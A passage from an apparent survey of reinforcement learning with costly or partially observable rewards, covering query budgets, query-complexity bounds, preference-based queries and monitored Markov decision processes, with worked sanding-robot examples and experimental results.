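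A fixed budget suits salaried experts better than a price per query. If a finisher can inspect 40 tabletops a day and earns the same wage for five as for 40, another grade costs nothing until the day is full. Unused inspections are lost at the end of the day, so the robot should use them even for grades of little value. Confidence-budget matching assumes that queries carry over, and Efroni and colleagues leave budgets that expire to future work. A project deadline has a similar effect, because queries left over on the last day have no later use.

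Neither a fixed price per query nor a fixed budget describes a shared review queue well. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) studies a platform that sends some posts to human reviewers. The usual model has a fixed query cost and returns the answer at once, but on this platform every extra post can delay the others, and the number of available reviewers changes over time. The paper's algorithm weighs the harm a post might do and the value of learning from its review against the delay the review would add. Suppose a grade takes three minutes and holds up ten other items, each of which loses 0.02 in reward per minute. The query cost is then 0.6, or zero if no other item has to wait. Krueger and colleagues suggest letting the query cost vary with the situation in this way, perhaps with the human judge setting it at the time.

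### Putting a price in units of reward

The workshop can calculate c easily because labels and tabletops both have prices in pounds. In a medical trial, it is hard to compare £5,000 for a test with a patient's recovery. Efroni and colleagues raise the same objection for recommendation systems, where there is no clear way to measure how much users dislike being asked for feedback. A limit of one request per user per week is much easier to state.

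The scale of the rewards also matters when each query has a price. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy for an ordinary MDP, but if the query cost c stays the same, it halves c relative to the rewards. Schulze and Evans point out that c matters only in relation to the total reward the agent can expect. A fixed budget of 100 queries is the same limit at any reward scale.

Setting a budget still means judging what queries are worth. A manager who allows two queries in the earlier example is acting as if each costs between 2 and 3. No fixed fee could justify a budget of one, since anyone willing to pay for one query should also pay for the second. For a two-armed bandit with a million rounds and a budget of 10,000, the regret bound has a term T√(A/B) of about 14,000, and one more query lowers it by about 0.7. With a budget of 40,000, the term is half as large and one more query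 lowers it by only about 0.09. The constants in such bounds are too loose to use these figures as actual prices, but the figures show how quickly the value of an extra query can fall as the budget grows.

When the number of queries is truly limited, setting the limit directly avoids a search for the penalty per query that produces it. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a method that adjusted the penalty during training needed one. They also argue that a stated limit is easier to check, while lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may be better when the quantity is something to trade off rather than a firm requirement.

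Some contracts set both a fee per label and a maximum bill. The agent must then subtract c for each query and keep k in its state. It should query only if the answer is worth more than the fee plus the value of saving that query for later.

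## 2022: how many reward queries are enough

To set a query budget, a manager needs to know roughly how many queries an agent requires. *Query complexity* is the number of reward queries needed to guarantee a good policy. The guarantee is usually that, whatever the true rewards are, the policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the query complexity is 1,000 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, an agent with 1,000 queries has at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a policy whose expected return per episode is within 0.1 of the best possible.

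Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need a separate count of reward queries, because the agent sees a reward at every step. Researchers measure its *sample complexity*, the number of episodes the agent needs to learn both the transitions and the rewards. When steps are easy to run but rewards are hard to obtain, an agent might run a million episodes and ask for only 100 rewards.

### Exploring without any rewards

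Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that explores without seeing any rewards. The agent first collects transitions, then receives a complete reward function and has to find a good policy without taking another step in the environment. The same data must work for every reward function, even one that an adversary picks afterwards.

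1. For each state s and each step h of the episode, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in s at step h, and 0 otherwise. A standard learning algorithm finds policies that collect this reward, and so reach s at step h as often as possible.
2. The agent pools all these policies. It repeatedly picks one at random, runs it for an episode and records the transitions.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded episodes.
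4. When it receives a reward function, it plans as if its estimates were exact.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't learn what happens there, but Jin and colleagues show that it can ignore them. They call a state *significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it with probability at least ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps in an episode. There are at most SH insignificant pairs of state and step, and reaching one can change the return by at most H, so together they change a policy's expected return by at most SH × H × ε/(2SH²) = ε/2.

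In each significant state, the recorded data include each action at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy would take it there, where A is the number of actions. So if a policy visits a significant state often, the data include many visits to that state too. With enough episodes, the agent can estimate the return of every policy to within ε, under any reward function. If it picks the policy with the highest estimate, it loses at most 2ε, because it may overrate that policy by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε.

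Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the first phase takes at most

H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε

episodes. The second term grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but it isn't always small. With 10 states and five steps, it is the larger of the two unless ε is below 0.0004.

Jin and colleagues also prove that any such method needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, which is S times as many as for a single known reward function. With a known reward, the agent only has to estimate the average future reward after each action, but to prepare for any reward, it has to learn the probabilities of all S next states.

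In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) list a later bound of S²AH³/ε², without the second term. They also prove that an agent that knows all M reward functions in advance needs only about SAH³ log M/ε² episodes. With 100 states and 1,000 reward functions, this replaces a factor of S = 100 with log M ≈ 7. They describe earlier work with the same leading term for an agent that sees the M functions only after it finishes exploring, as long as the functions weren't chosen in response to its data.

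These bounds count episodes, not reward queries. Jin and colleagues remark that learning the rewards is typically not the main difficulty, because the agent must visit every significant state many times anyway and could observe the rewards as it went, but this reasoning holds only if observing rewards is free.

### Counting queries for a linear reward

An agent that has finished exploring could query every state and action separately, but it needs far fewer queries if the rewards follow a simple pattern. Suppose the sanding robot has 10 speeds and its sandpaper has 10 levels of wear, giving 100 combinations. Speed x and wear y both run from 0 to 1, and the expected reward is

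r = w₀ + w₁x + w₂y.

This reward is linear in d = 3 features (1, x and y). The robot knows the features but not their weights. Suppose first that each query reveals the exact expected reward.

| Speed | Wear | Answer | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | w₀ = 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | w₁ = −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | w₂ = −0.4 |

The robot can now calculate the other 97 rewards, such as 0.3 for the fastest speed with the most worn sheet. A fourth query would add no information. The choice of queries matters because three queries with fresh sheets would reveal nothing about w₂. In general, d queries are enough if their features are linearly independent, as *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) points out. Fewer than d can't determine every reward, but they may be enough to choose between policies, which is all IDRL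 is designed to do.

Real grades are pass or fail, so their variance is at most 1/4. Suppose the robot wants a standard error of at most 0.05 for every combination. If it estimates each combination separately, it needs 0.25/0.05² = 100 grades for each, or 10,000 in all. If it divides N grades equally among the four extreme combinations and fits the three weights, the variance of each estimate is at most 3 × 0.25/N, so 300 grades are enough. Using only the three combinations in the table would take 900, because the errors in all three would add up in the estimate for the fourth corner.

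The linear pattern saves 97 per cent of the queries with or without noise. But with noise, the number of queries depends on the accuracy required. Halving the standard error to 0.025 would take 1,200 grades instead of 300.

### How Kong and Yang choose queries

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, first presented in 2022, Kong and Yang (2023) found conditions under which the number of queries doesn't grow as ε shrinks. Their agent first explores without rewards and records a pool of states and actions for each step of the episode. It then asks a person to label some of them as good or bad.

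The labels are noisy. For a recorded state and action z, the person answers "good" with probability f\*(z). The true reward is 1 if f\*(z) is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The agent is given only a class of functions F that contains f\*.

1. For each z in the pool, the agent looks for two functions in F that nearly agree on everything it has selected so far but differ as much as possible at z. This difference is the *width* at z.
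2. It selects the z with the greatest width, recalculates the widths and repeats until it has N selections.
3. The person labels all N selections in one batch.
4. The agent fits a function from F to the labels by least squares. It sets the reward to 1 where the fitted value is above 1/2 and to 0 elsewhere.
5. It plans with these rewards and the recorded transitions.

The widths don't depend on the labels, so the agent can make all its selections before the person answers.

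Kong and Yang use the *eluder dimension* to generalise the count of d features. An input depends on earlier inputs if any two functions in F that nearly agree on the earlier ones must also nearly agree on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list in which no input depends on those before it. For linear rewards, it is roughly d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kong and Yang define dim(F) as the larger of the eluder dimension and a measure of how many functions it takes to approximate all of F.

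Their bound on the total number of queries is, again without constants and logarithmic factors,

H × dim(F)²/Δ².

Kong and Yang assume that f\*(z) differs from 1/2 by more than a *margin* Δ for every state-action pair. If the person is right at least 80 per cent of the time on each pair, Δ is about 0.3. In their abstract, they treat Δ as a constant and give the bound as H × dim(F)².

The proof bounds the sum of the widths of the N selections for one step of the episode by about dim(F) × √N. Because widths never increase as the list grows and the agent always selects the greatest, no width in the pool at the end can exceed the average of the selected widths, which is at most about dim(F)/√N. When N is about dim(F)²/Δ², every width is smaller than the margin. The fitted function is then on the same side of 1/2 as f\* throughout the pool, so every recorded reward is correct. The factor H appears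 because the rewards may differ at each step of the episode.

Once those rewards are right, only better estimates of the transitions can improve the policy. The number of episodes still grows as 1/ε², but the number of queries doesn't grow. Standard algorithms must observe on the order of 1/ε² rewards.

Kong and Yang tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states, two steps per episode, five features and a margin of 0.05. To get within 0.02 of the best return, the agent needed about 70 labels, compared with about 200 if it picked them at random. To get within 0.01, it needed about 150. Needing more labels to get closer is consistent with the theorem, which gives a number of queries that is enough for any ε. With fewer labels, the agent may still have some rewards wrong, and more labels help.

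### Where the argument fails

The result depends heavily on there being only two possible rewards. Suppose slow sanding succeeds 80 per cent of the time and fast sanding 75 per cent. Under Kong and Yang's definition, both have a reward of 1, so they are equally good. In active reinforcement learning, the reward is the outcome itself, and slow sanding earns 0.05 more per tabletop. Detecting that difference takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 grades, and detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε².

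Kong and Yang extend their method to rewards with n + 1 evenly spaced levels. The margin then has to be below 1/(2n), because the boundaries between levels are only 1/n apart. So the number of queries grows at least as fast as n², and if the spacing between levels is as small as ε, it again grows with 1/ε².

The margin matters just as much with two levels. If a person calls a good surface good 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 26 labels is right with at least 99 per cent probability. If the person does so only 51 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives about 23,000 labels. An agent that doesn't know the margin can guess 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, checking after each guess whether its fitted values are far enough from 1/2. But if the margin can be arbitrarily small, no number of queries is enough for every problem.

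Kong and Yang also consider a weaker assumption, that policies seldom reach borderline cases. The probability of reaching a case within x of 1/2 must be at most c·x^α, for constants c and α. Their query bound then grows as 1/ε^(4/α), so if α = 1, halving ε multiplies the bound by 16. This is only an upper bound, and a better method might need fewer queries.

The agent also needs a class F that contains f\* and isn't too large. If every state-action pair has its own feature, d equals SA and the bound grows as S²A². Labelling each pair separately would take a number of queries proportional to SA, apart from logarithmic factors, so the general method has no advantage there. The eluder dimension can also be very large for simple nonlinear classes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that it is exponential even for a single ReLU, a common type of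 artificial neuron, though a different algorithm can learn that class more efficiently than the dimension suggests.

For environments with linear transitions, Kong and Yang must also assume that all the features are non-negative. The environment then behaves as if each action led to one of d hidden states, which determined the next visible state. This lets the agent apply what it learned from recorded states to states it has never visited.

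### Lower bounds and sharper results

*Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* gives lower bounds on regret when rewards are noisy and can have any average value. With A actions and B queries, any agent has an expected regret of at least T√(A/B)/140 over T rounds on some bandit problem. For linear rewards with d features, the bound is dT/(80√B). To lose no more than ε per round on every problem, an agent therefore needs on the order of A/ε² queries in the first case and d²/ε² in the second. These results are consistent with Kong and Yang's, which assume a fixed margin, because the differences between actions in the hard problems shrink with ε.

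*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) uses a margin closer to what an agent needs for its decisions. The learner faces a new situation in each round and can ask an expert which of two actions is better. It asks only when the expert's earlier answers leave more than one action that could be the best. It makes at most about d²/Δ² queries, where d is now the eluder dimension and Δ is the smallest gap in any situation between the best action and the next best. The learner doesn't need to know Δ. However, a single situation where the two best actions are nearly equal makes Δ tiny, and the bound then allows a query in every round.

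*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) extends this work to whole episodes. The agent runs two policies, and if reward functions sampled from its current estimates disagree by more than a threshold, it asks which episode was better. With a threshold of T^(−β), where β is at most 1/2, its regret over T rounds grows as T^(1−β) and its number of queries as T^(2β). A lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues shows that no algorithm can improve how this trade-off depends on T, although Wu and Sun say that the dependence on the number of features and the episode length may be loose.

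*Ask to Learn* (2026) studies an agent that starts with recorded data and can ask collaborators further questions. It gives a lower bound on the number of questions the agent needs, based on how close the competing policies are and how variable the results are where those policies differ. The paper's algorithm directs its questions to the comparisons that these two factors make difficult.

### Why a bound doesn't tell the agent when to stop

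*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) treats research on the number of labels as separate from active reinforcement learning. A query bound doesn't include a fee, so someone has to choose ε without taking the fee into account. Wu and Sun's trade-off shows how much the choice of ε matters. The table uses T = 1,000,000, omits all constants and adds a fee of 1 per query.

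| β | Regret before fees | Queries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 32,600 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

All three choices are optimal according to the lower bound, but the total for one is 50 times the total for another. The total is lowest near β = 1/3, where it grows as T^(2/3), as it does for bandits with a fee.

The constants also matter when an agent decides how many labels to request. In Kong and Yang's simulation, H × dim(F)²/Δ² is 2 × 25/0.0025 = 20,000 before any constants, but about 150 labels were enough to get within 0.01 of the best return. An agent that followed the formula would request more than 100 times as many labels as it needed for that accuracy.

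An agent with a prior shouldn't use a worst-case count to decide how many grades to buy, even if the count is exact. In the earlier 13-step example, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and an unknown action. When each grade costs 0.3, the Bayes-optimal agent buys one. By a standard inequality, 150 grades are enough to be 95 per cent sure of losing no more than 0.1 per step, whatever the unknown success rate is, but they would cost 45 and the agent can't earn more than 13 in total.

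Kong and Yang's agent is also allowed two things that an agent in active reinforcement learning isn't. It can ask about steps it took long ago, and any reward it loses while exploring doesn't count against it. The second difference can matter a great deal. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) shows that for some classes of reward functions, no algorithm can both find the best action with close to the fewest possible queries and keep its regret low along the way.

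An agent with a prior still needs a stopping rule that takes the price into account. The second version of Wu and Sun's method starts with a prior over rewards and transitions and updates it by Bayes' rule, but it still asks for a comparison whenever the sampled rewards differ by more than a threshold chosen in advance. With the same threshold, it would ask for the same comparisons whether each cost a penny or £1,000.

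## 2024: monitored Markov decision processes

Models with fees, budgets or query bounds let the agent see any reward it asks for. In practice it often can't, because a sensor is off or a supervisor has gone home. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes such cases by adding a second process, the *monitor*, which determines whether the agent sees each reward.

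The main example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the house. If it spills water while the owner is out, it sees no reward, but the spill is just as bad. We can't always treat the feedback as delayed, because the water may dry before the owner returns. The robot can also influence what feedback it gets without paying for it. For example, it can wait until the owner is home to try a new way of washing dishes, or work in a room with a sensor.

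In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses whether to request the reward, and a request always reveals the exact reward at a constant cost. With a monitor, the agent may be unable to request the reward directly, or its request may fail. Being monitored may cost nothing or even earn a reward, and the reward the agent sees may be inaccurate.

### The environment and the monitor

A *monitored MDP*, or Mon-MDP, has three parts:

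- The *environment* is an ordinary MDP with states sᵉ, actions aᵉ and rewards rᵉ.
- The *monitor* has its own states sᵐ, actions aᵐ and rewards rᵐ. A negative rᵐ is a charge for monitoring.
- The *monitor function* takes rᵉ, sᵐ and aᵐ and returns what the agent sees, which is either a number or the blank, ⊥.

At each step, the agent sees both states and chooses both actions. The monitor's next state can depend on what happens in the environment, so the robot can turn on a sensor by walking up to it and pressing a button. But the monitor never changes rᵉ. The agent's aim is to maximise

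E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ) ],

where rᵉ counts whether or not the agent sees it.

The fixed query cost of Krueger and colleagues corresponds to a monitor with one state and two actions:

| Monitor action | Monitor reward | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| ask | −c | the reward |
| don't ask | 0 | a blank |

The total rᵉ + rᵐ is then r − cq, the net payoff in active reinforcement learning.

Other arrangements need more monitor states. For a query budget, the monitor's state is the number of queries left, and requests return a blank once it reaches zero. For a shared review queue, the state could be the number of items waiting, with a higher charge per request when the queue is long.

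### A button across the workshop

Suppose the workshop replaces the finisher with a scanner that grades every tabletop while it is on. The scanner's button is two steps from the robot's bench. The scanner is initially off, and each step that ends with it on carries a penalty of 0.2.

The robot's usual method earns 0.6 per tabletop on average. A new method either always earns 1 or always earns 0, with equal probability. Walking and pressing the button earn nothing, and there is no discounting.

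The environment's state is the robot's position, and the monitor's state is on or off. The robot has no monitor action to choose, since it can only change the monitor by pressing the button, which is an action in the environment. If it stays at the bench, it could try the new method a hundred times and get a hundred blanks. To learn anything, it has to make a trip:

| Step | What the robot does | Scanner after the step | Expected loss compared with usual sanding |
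|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | walks to the button | off | 1.2 |
| 3 | presses it | on | 0.8 |
| 4–5 | walks back | on | 1.6 |
| 6 | tries the new method | on | 0.3 |

The test lowers the robot's total reward by 3.9 and leaves the scanner on. Turning it off takes a second trip of five steps. If the new method works, this trip lowers the total by another 5.4, because the robot gives up five good tabletops and is charged for two more steps of scanning. If the method doesn't work, the trip lowers the total by 3.4. The robot loses less by making the trip than by leaving the scanner on if more than 27 steps remain when the method works, or more than 17 when it doesn't.

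If n steps remain after the test and n is above 27, the expected gain from the whole plan is

½ × (0.4n − 5.4) − ½ × 3.4 − 3.9 = 0.2n − 8.3.

This is positive when n is at least 42, so the robot should make the trip only if the job lasts at least 48 steps. If it could buy a grade at the bench for 0.2, the test would cost only 0.3 and be worthwhile in a three-step job.

A single step of monitoring costs the same in both cases, but most of the trip's cost comes from lost work and from scanning while the robot walks. The trip is also harder to plan because its first five steps reveal nothing about the new method. A planner that looks only five steps ahead will find costs and no benefit.

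### When the agent can find the best policy

Every Mon-MDP with bounded rewards and discounting has an optimal policy, because rᵉ + rᵐ is well defined even when the agent can't see all of it. The agent may still be unable to find that policy. Parisi and colleagues prove that one algorithm always converges to an optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions and three conditions hold:

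1. The agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other.
2. For every state and action in the environment, there is some way for the agent to see the reward.
3. The monitor is *truthful*, meaning that it shows either the exact reward or a blank.

The algorithm keeps an average of the rewards it has seen for each environment state and action. If the agent never stops exploring, the first two conditions ensure that it sees every reward again and again. Truthfulness ensures that the averages approach the true expected rewards. Ordinary Q-learning can then use the averages in place of the rewards, and it converges to an optimal policy if the agent explores less and less often and the learning rate falls suitably.

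A budget that never refills breaks the first condition, because an agent that has used its last query can't return to a state where it has one left. A daily allowance can satisfy the condition. The theorem gives no upper bound on how many steps the agent needs or how much it pays for monitoring while it learns.

An example shows why truthfulness matters. An agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and can ask for monitoring without penalty. Going from A to B and back earns 2 in one direction and −10 in the other, a total of −8. Going from B to C and back earns 1 in one direction and −1 in the other, a total of 0, so the best policy is to keep moving between B and C. If the monitor limits every reward to between −1 and 1, as is common in reinforcement learning, both round trips appear to earn 1 and −1, and the agent can't tell that one is much worse.

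The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a monitor that always hides the reward for an unavoidable opening step breaks the second condition, but the agent can still find the best policy.

The paper's formal definition of *solvable* allows for such cases. Two Mon-MDPs are indistinguishable if every policy gives the agent the same chance of seeing any given sequence of states and visible rewards in both. A Mon-MDP is solvable if a single policy is optimal in every Mon-MDP indistinguishable from it. Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which even one permanently hidden reward makes the problem unsolvable.

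If the hidden reward determines which of two routes is better, the problem is unsolvable by either standard, though the agent may still learn to avoid a third route that is clearly bad. If the monitor always returns blanks, the problem is *hopeless*, because the agent can learn nothing about the environment's rewards.

### What to do with a blank

An agent that treats an unseen reward as zero can keep negative rewards out of its total by not asking to see them. In the example with A, B and C, it would ask for monitoring only when it was about to receive a positive reward. The round trip between A and B would then appear to earn 2, when it actually loses 8.

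Parisi and colleagues tested this and other ways of treating blanks on a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in one corner and earns 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. They began with three tasks:

- In *Simple*, the agent can ask to see its reward at any step for a fee of 0.2.
- *Penalty* has the same monitor, but some cells carry a reward of −10.
- *Button* has the same penalties, but the agent turns the monitor on or off by moving into a button on the wall. Each step with the monitor on costs 0.2. The monitor is equally likely to start on or off.

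In Simple and Penalty, the best policy never asks for monitoring. In Button, if the monitor starts on, the best policy turns it off on the way to the goal.

They adapted Q-learning in five ways.

The agent that treated blanks as zero paid to see the reward at the goal, because the goal seemed to be worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 when seen and nothing when unseen. It also walked through penalty cells without asking for monitoring. Other fixed values didn't solve the problem. When blanks counted as −10, the agent always sought monitoring. When they counted as 1, it avoided both monitoring and the goal, since wandering unseen appeared to earn 1 at every step.

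The second version made no update after a blank. In Simple and Penalty, it learned to ask for monitoring at every step, because it learned only from monitored steps. In Button, it acted at random whenever the monitor was off.

A Bayesian agent also ignores unobserved rewards when it updates its belief about the reward, but it still learns from the transition and counts the reward it expects to have earned. This version of Q-learning does neither, because it skips the whole update.

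The third version, *Joint*, kept one table of values for environment rewards and another for monitor rewards, then chose the actions with the highest sum. It solved Simple and Penalty but not Button. Each table's values are calculated as if the agent will later maximize only that table's reward, but the two rewards may require different actions. Suppose an agent can go left for an environment reward of 1 or right for a monitor reward of 1, and either move ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, waiting one step is worth 0.99 in each table, or 1.98 in total, while going left or right is worth only 1. The agent therefore waits forever and earns nothing. In Button, the same flaw made the agent keep walking into a wall in its starting cell when the monitor was on.

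*Sequential* used the same two tables but chose the environment action first, based only on environment rewards. It also failed in Button, because pressing the button earns no environment reward, so the agent went to the goal and left the monitor on. Under the same three conditions, it is guaranteed to work if monitoring never gives the agent a reason to act differently in the environment.

The fifth version, *Reward Model*, is the algorithm from the convergence proof, and it solved all three tasks. After every step, it updates its values with the average reward observed so far for that environment state and action, even if the latest reward was hidden. This average plays the same role as E_b[r(s, a)] in the Bellman equation for active reinforcement learning.

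Reward Model also relies on the monitor's state being separate from the environment's. Once the agent has seen a penalty, it expects the same penalty when the monitor is off. If it merged the two states and learned a separate reward for each combination, it would have no data for the unmonitored ones. The table still can't supply a reward that the agent has never seen in any monitor state. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the table with a learned function that can generalise from monitored states to unmonitored ones.

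### Harder monitors and slower learning

The researchers added three monitors that were harder to learn with:

- *N-Monitor* has five monitors, one of which is on at random at each step. Asking that one reveals the reward and costs 0.2. Asking any other returns a blank and pays 0.001.
- *Limited-Time* starts each episode with the monitor on. At each step, it has a 20 per cent chance of turning off for the rest of the episode, and the agent can't affect this.
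- *Limited-Use* has a battery that lasts for seven monitored steps. The agent can turn the monitor on and off without a fee, and it earns an extra 1 if the battery is empty when it reaches the goal.

In Limited-Use, the best policy is to turn on the monitor, wait for the battery to run down and then go to the goal.

The table shows the average number of steps each method took to settle on an optimal policy, counting only successful runs. Each method had 100 runs of 10,000 steps on each task. The *Oracle* sees every environment reward but still incurs the monitor's charges.

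| Task | Oracle | Reward Model | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | 160 | 134 | 130 |
| Penalty | 353 | 445 | 533 | 535 |
| Button | 612 | 662 | never | never |
| N-Monitor | 1,568 | 2,146 | 1,639 | never |
| Limited-Time | 1,911 | 2,109 (97% of runs) | 2,728 (72%) | 2,755 (73%) |
| Limited-Use | 2,157 | 2,252 | never | 2,940 (99%) |

The versions that treated blanks as zero or skipped updates never found an optimal policy on any task. Reward Model was the only method without the Oracle's information that could solve all six tasks. Sequential was faster on N-Monitor, probably because it ignored the rewards of 0.001 when deciding where to move. With the other methods, those small rewards distracted the agent until it had seen the reward at the goal.

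Hidden rewards slowed learning much more when the rewards were noisy. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each reward and extended the runs to 100,000 steps. Reward Model then took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as many steps as the Oracle. It still succeeded in at least 97 per cent of runs on every task, while Sequential and Joint never did. Their failure may be partly due to the learning rate, which was fixed at 1. At that rate, each update replaces the old value, so the noise can't average out. Reward Model avoids this because it keeps its own averages, and the researchers gave the Oracle the same averages to make the comparison fair.

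All these agents explored by choosing random actions, which wastes monitoring. In Limited-Time, for example, the monitor stays on for about five steps on average if the episode doesn't end first. A better agent would use those steps to try actions whose rewards it hadn't yet seen.

Random exploration also runs up fees, which the table leaves out because the researchers scored the policy that each agent would follow if it stopped exploring. In the runs without noise, the share of random choices fell steadily from 100 per cent to zero over 10,000 steps. In Simple, half of those choices would include a request, so an agent would make about 2,500 random requests and pay 500 in fees, while reaching the goal earns only 1. It would keep making these requests even though it typically found the best policy within 160 steps.

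## 2024 and 2025: exploring when some rewards can never be seen

The agents in the first experiments on monitored MDPs explored at random, which wasted monitoring. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi and colleagues showed that optimism, the usual alternative, can fail completely when rewards are hidden. They proposed a way of exploring that doesn't depend on rewards.

### An estimate that never falls

Their example is the corridor with a small coin at the left end, a large coin at the right end, and a button that makes the coins' rewards visible at a cost. Suppose the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, and the agent starts one step from the small coin and eight steps from the large one. An optimistic agent first assumes both are worth 1. With γ = 0.99, it values the small coin at 0.99 and the large one at 0.92, so it goes left.

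The agent sees a blank instead of its reward, so it keeps its estimate for the small coin. It goes left again in every later episode and collects the same unseen 0.1. If it saw the reward, its estimate would fall to 0.1, and it would try the other end next time. Pressing the button would correct the mistake, but the button has a known cost. As with a simple query price, the agent's raised estimates give it no reason to pay for information.

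Adding visible rewards doesn't necessarily help. Suppose every empty cell gives a penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. The agent sees these penalties at every step, and they get smaller towards the right. It still goes left, because taking the nearest coin ends the episode and so stops the penalties.

The reward model from the earlier experiments doesn't solve the problem either. It replaces each unseen reward with the average of the rewards seen so far, but it has no coin rewards to average until the agent presses the button. Its poor estimates make the agent explore badly, so the estimates don't improve.

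### Heading for the least-visited pair

Parisi and colleagues avoid this circularity by keeping exploration separate from estimated rewards. Their agent counts how often it has tried each pair of a joint state and a joint action. "Joint" means that the pair includes the states and actions of both the environment and the monitor, so collecting a coin with the monitor on is a different pair from collecting it with the monitor off. At each step t, the agent does the following:

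1. It picks the pair with the lowest count as its goal. It breaks ties in a fixed order, so it keeps the same goal until it gets there.
2. It calculates ln t / N, where N is the goal's count.
3. If the result is above a threshold, it takes the action that leads most directly to the goal.
4. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The experiments used a threshold of 0.01, so at step 10,000 the agent explores unless it has tried every pair at least 921 times. By step 1,000,000 the requirement has risen only to 1,382, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

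To reach a goal, the agent learns a separate table of values, called an *S-function*, for each possible goal pair. The table estimates how many times the agent will take that pair from now on, with later visits discounted, if it heads there as directly as it can. The agent learns the table by Q-learning, using an invented reward of 1 for taking the goal pair and 0 for anything else. Jin and colleagues used similar rewards in a separate phase before the agent received a reward function, whereas here the agent can switch between exploring and exploiting at any step.

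These tables stay accurate when a reward is hidden, because the agent always observes its state and action. In the corridor, the state-action pairs with the monitor on have a count of zero until the agent tries them, so it will press the button and collect each coin with the monitor on, whatever its estimate of the coins' value.

The tables take up a lot of memory. A 6 × 6 grid with five moves and the option to ask for the reward has 360 state-action pairs. Each pair needs a table with 360 entries, so the tables hold 129,600 numbers in all.

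### The guarantee and its price

Suppose the agent can get from anywhere to any goal in at most D steps on average. In its first t steps, it sets out for any one pair at most about ln t / 0.01 times. With n pairs, the expected share of steps it spends exploring is below

nD × (ln t / 0.01 + 1) / t.

This share approaches zero, while the count of every pair keeps growing. The agent's behaviour therefore converges to an optimal policy under the same three conditions as the earlier convergence proof.

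The guarantee is weak in the early stages. With 24 pairs and D = 20, the limit on exploration is 66 per cent of the first million steps. It falls to 0.9 per cent after 100 million steps.

In each of eight small environments, the tests gave the agent fully visible rewards and then five monitors. Three monitors worked much like those in the earlier Simple, Button and N-Monitor tasks. The fourth hid non-zero rewards half the time, and the fifth showed rewards only after the agent had taken several penalized actions in the right order.

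The experiments compared the new method with five others, including pure optimism and several mixtures of random actions and bonuses. All of them used a reward model. Over 100 runs of each combination, only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs across all environments and monitors.

Pure optimism did very well when all rewards were visible and the environment had no randomness, but hiding non-zero rewards half the time made it settle on worse policies. The new method's advantage was not significant on *River Swim*, a chain of six states where a current pushes the agent away from the large reward.

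In one 40,000-step run of River Swim with the button, the new method tried each of the 24 pairs between 374 and 3,425 times. The other methods tried most of the pairs with the monitor on only a few times, and some of them never.

This even coverage is expensive when monitoring has a price. In the 6 × 6 grid where the agent could pay 0.2 to see its reward, it saw about 7,500 rewards over 15,000 training steps. It therefore paid about 1,500 in fees, in a task where an episode can earn at most 1. As in the earlier experiments, the published scores leave out these fees.

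The agent never reached the threshold for exploiting in these runs. On the 6 × 6 grid, it would have needed about 470,000 steps even if it had spread its visits evenly. If fees counted against the agent, it would need a much higher threshold or a reason to skip pairs that don't matter.

### Defining success when a reward stays hidden

The 2024 guarantee applies only if every reward can be seen in at least some circumstances. Kazemipour and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. An agent can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it can never see. The hidden thing is either another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, and the agent can't find out which by exploring.

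They therefore change the goal to finding a *minimax-optimal* policy, which is the best policy for the worst of the monitored MDPs that the agent can't distinguish from the true one. In that worst case, every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value, r_min. In the example, the minimax-optimal choice is the gold.

If every reward is visible somewhere, only one monitored MDP fits the observations, and a minimax-optimal policy is optimal. Active reinforcement learning with a fixed fee is an example, because every request to see a reward succeeds.

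This standard is also less extreme than the minimax rule in the earlier 13-step example, where the agent never tested an unknown action. Here the agent assumes the worst only about rewards that no test can reveal.

### Bonuses, caution and episodes for looking

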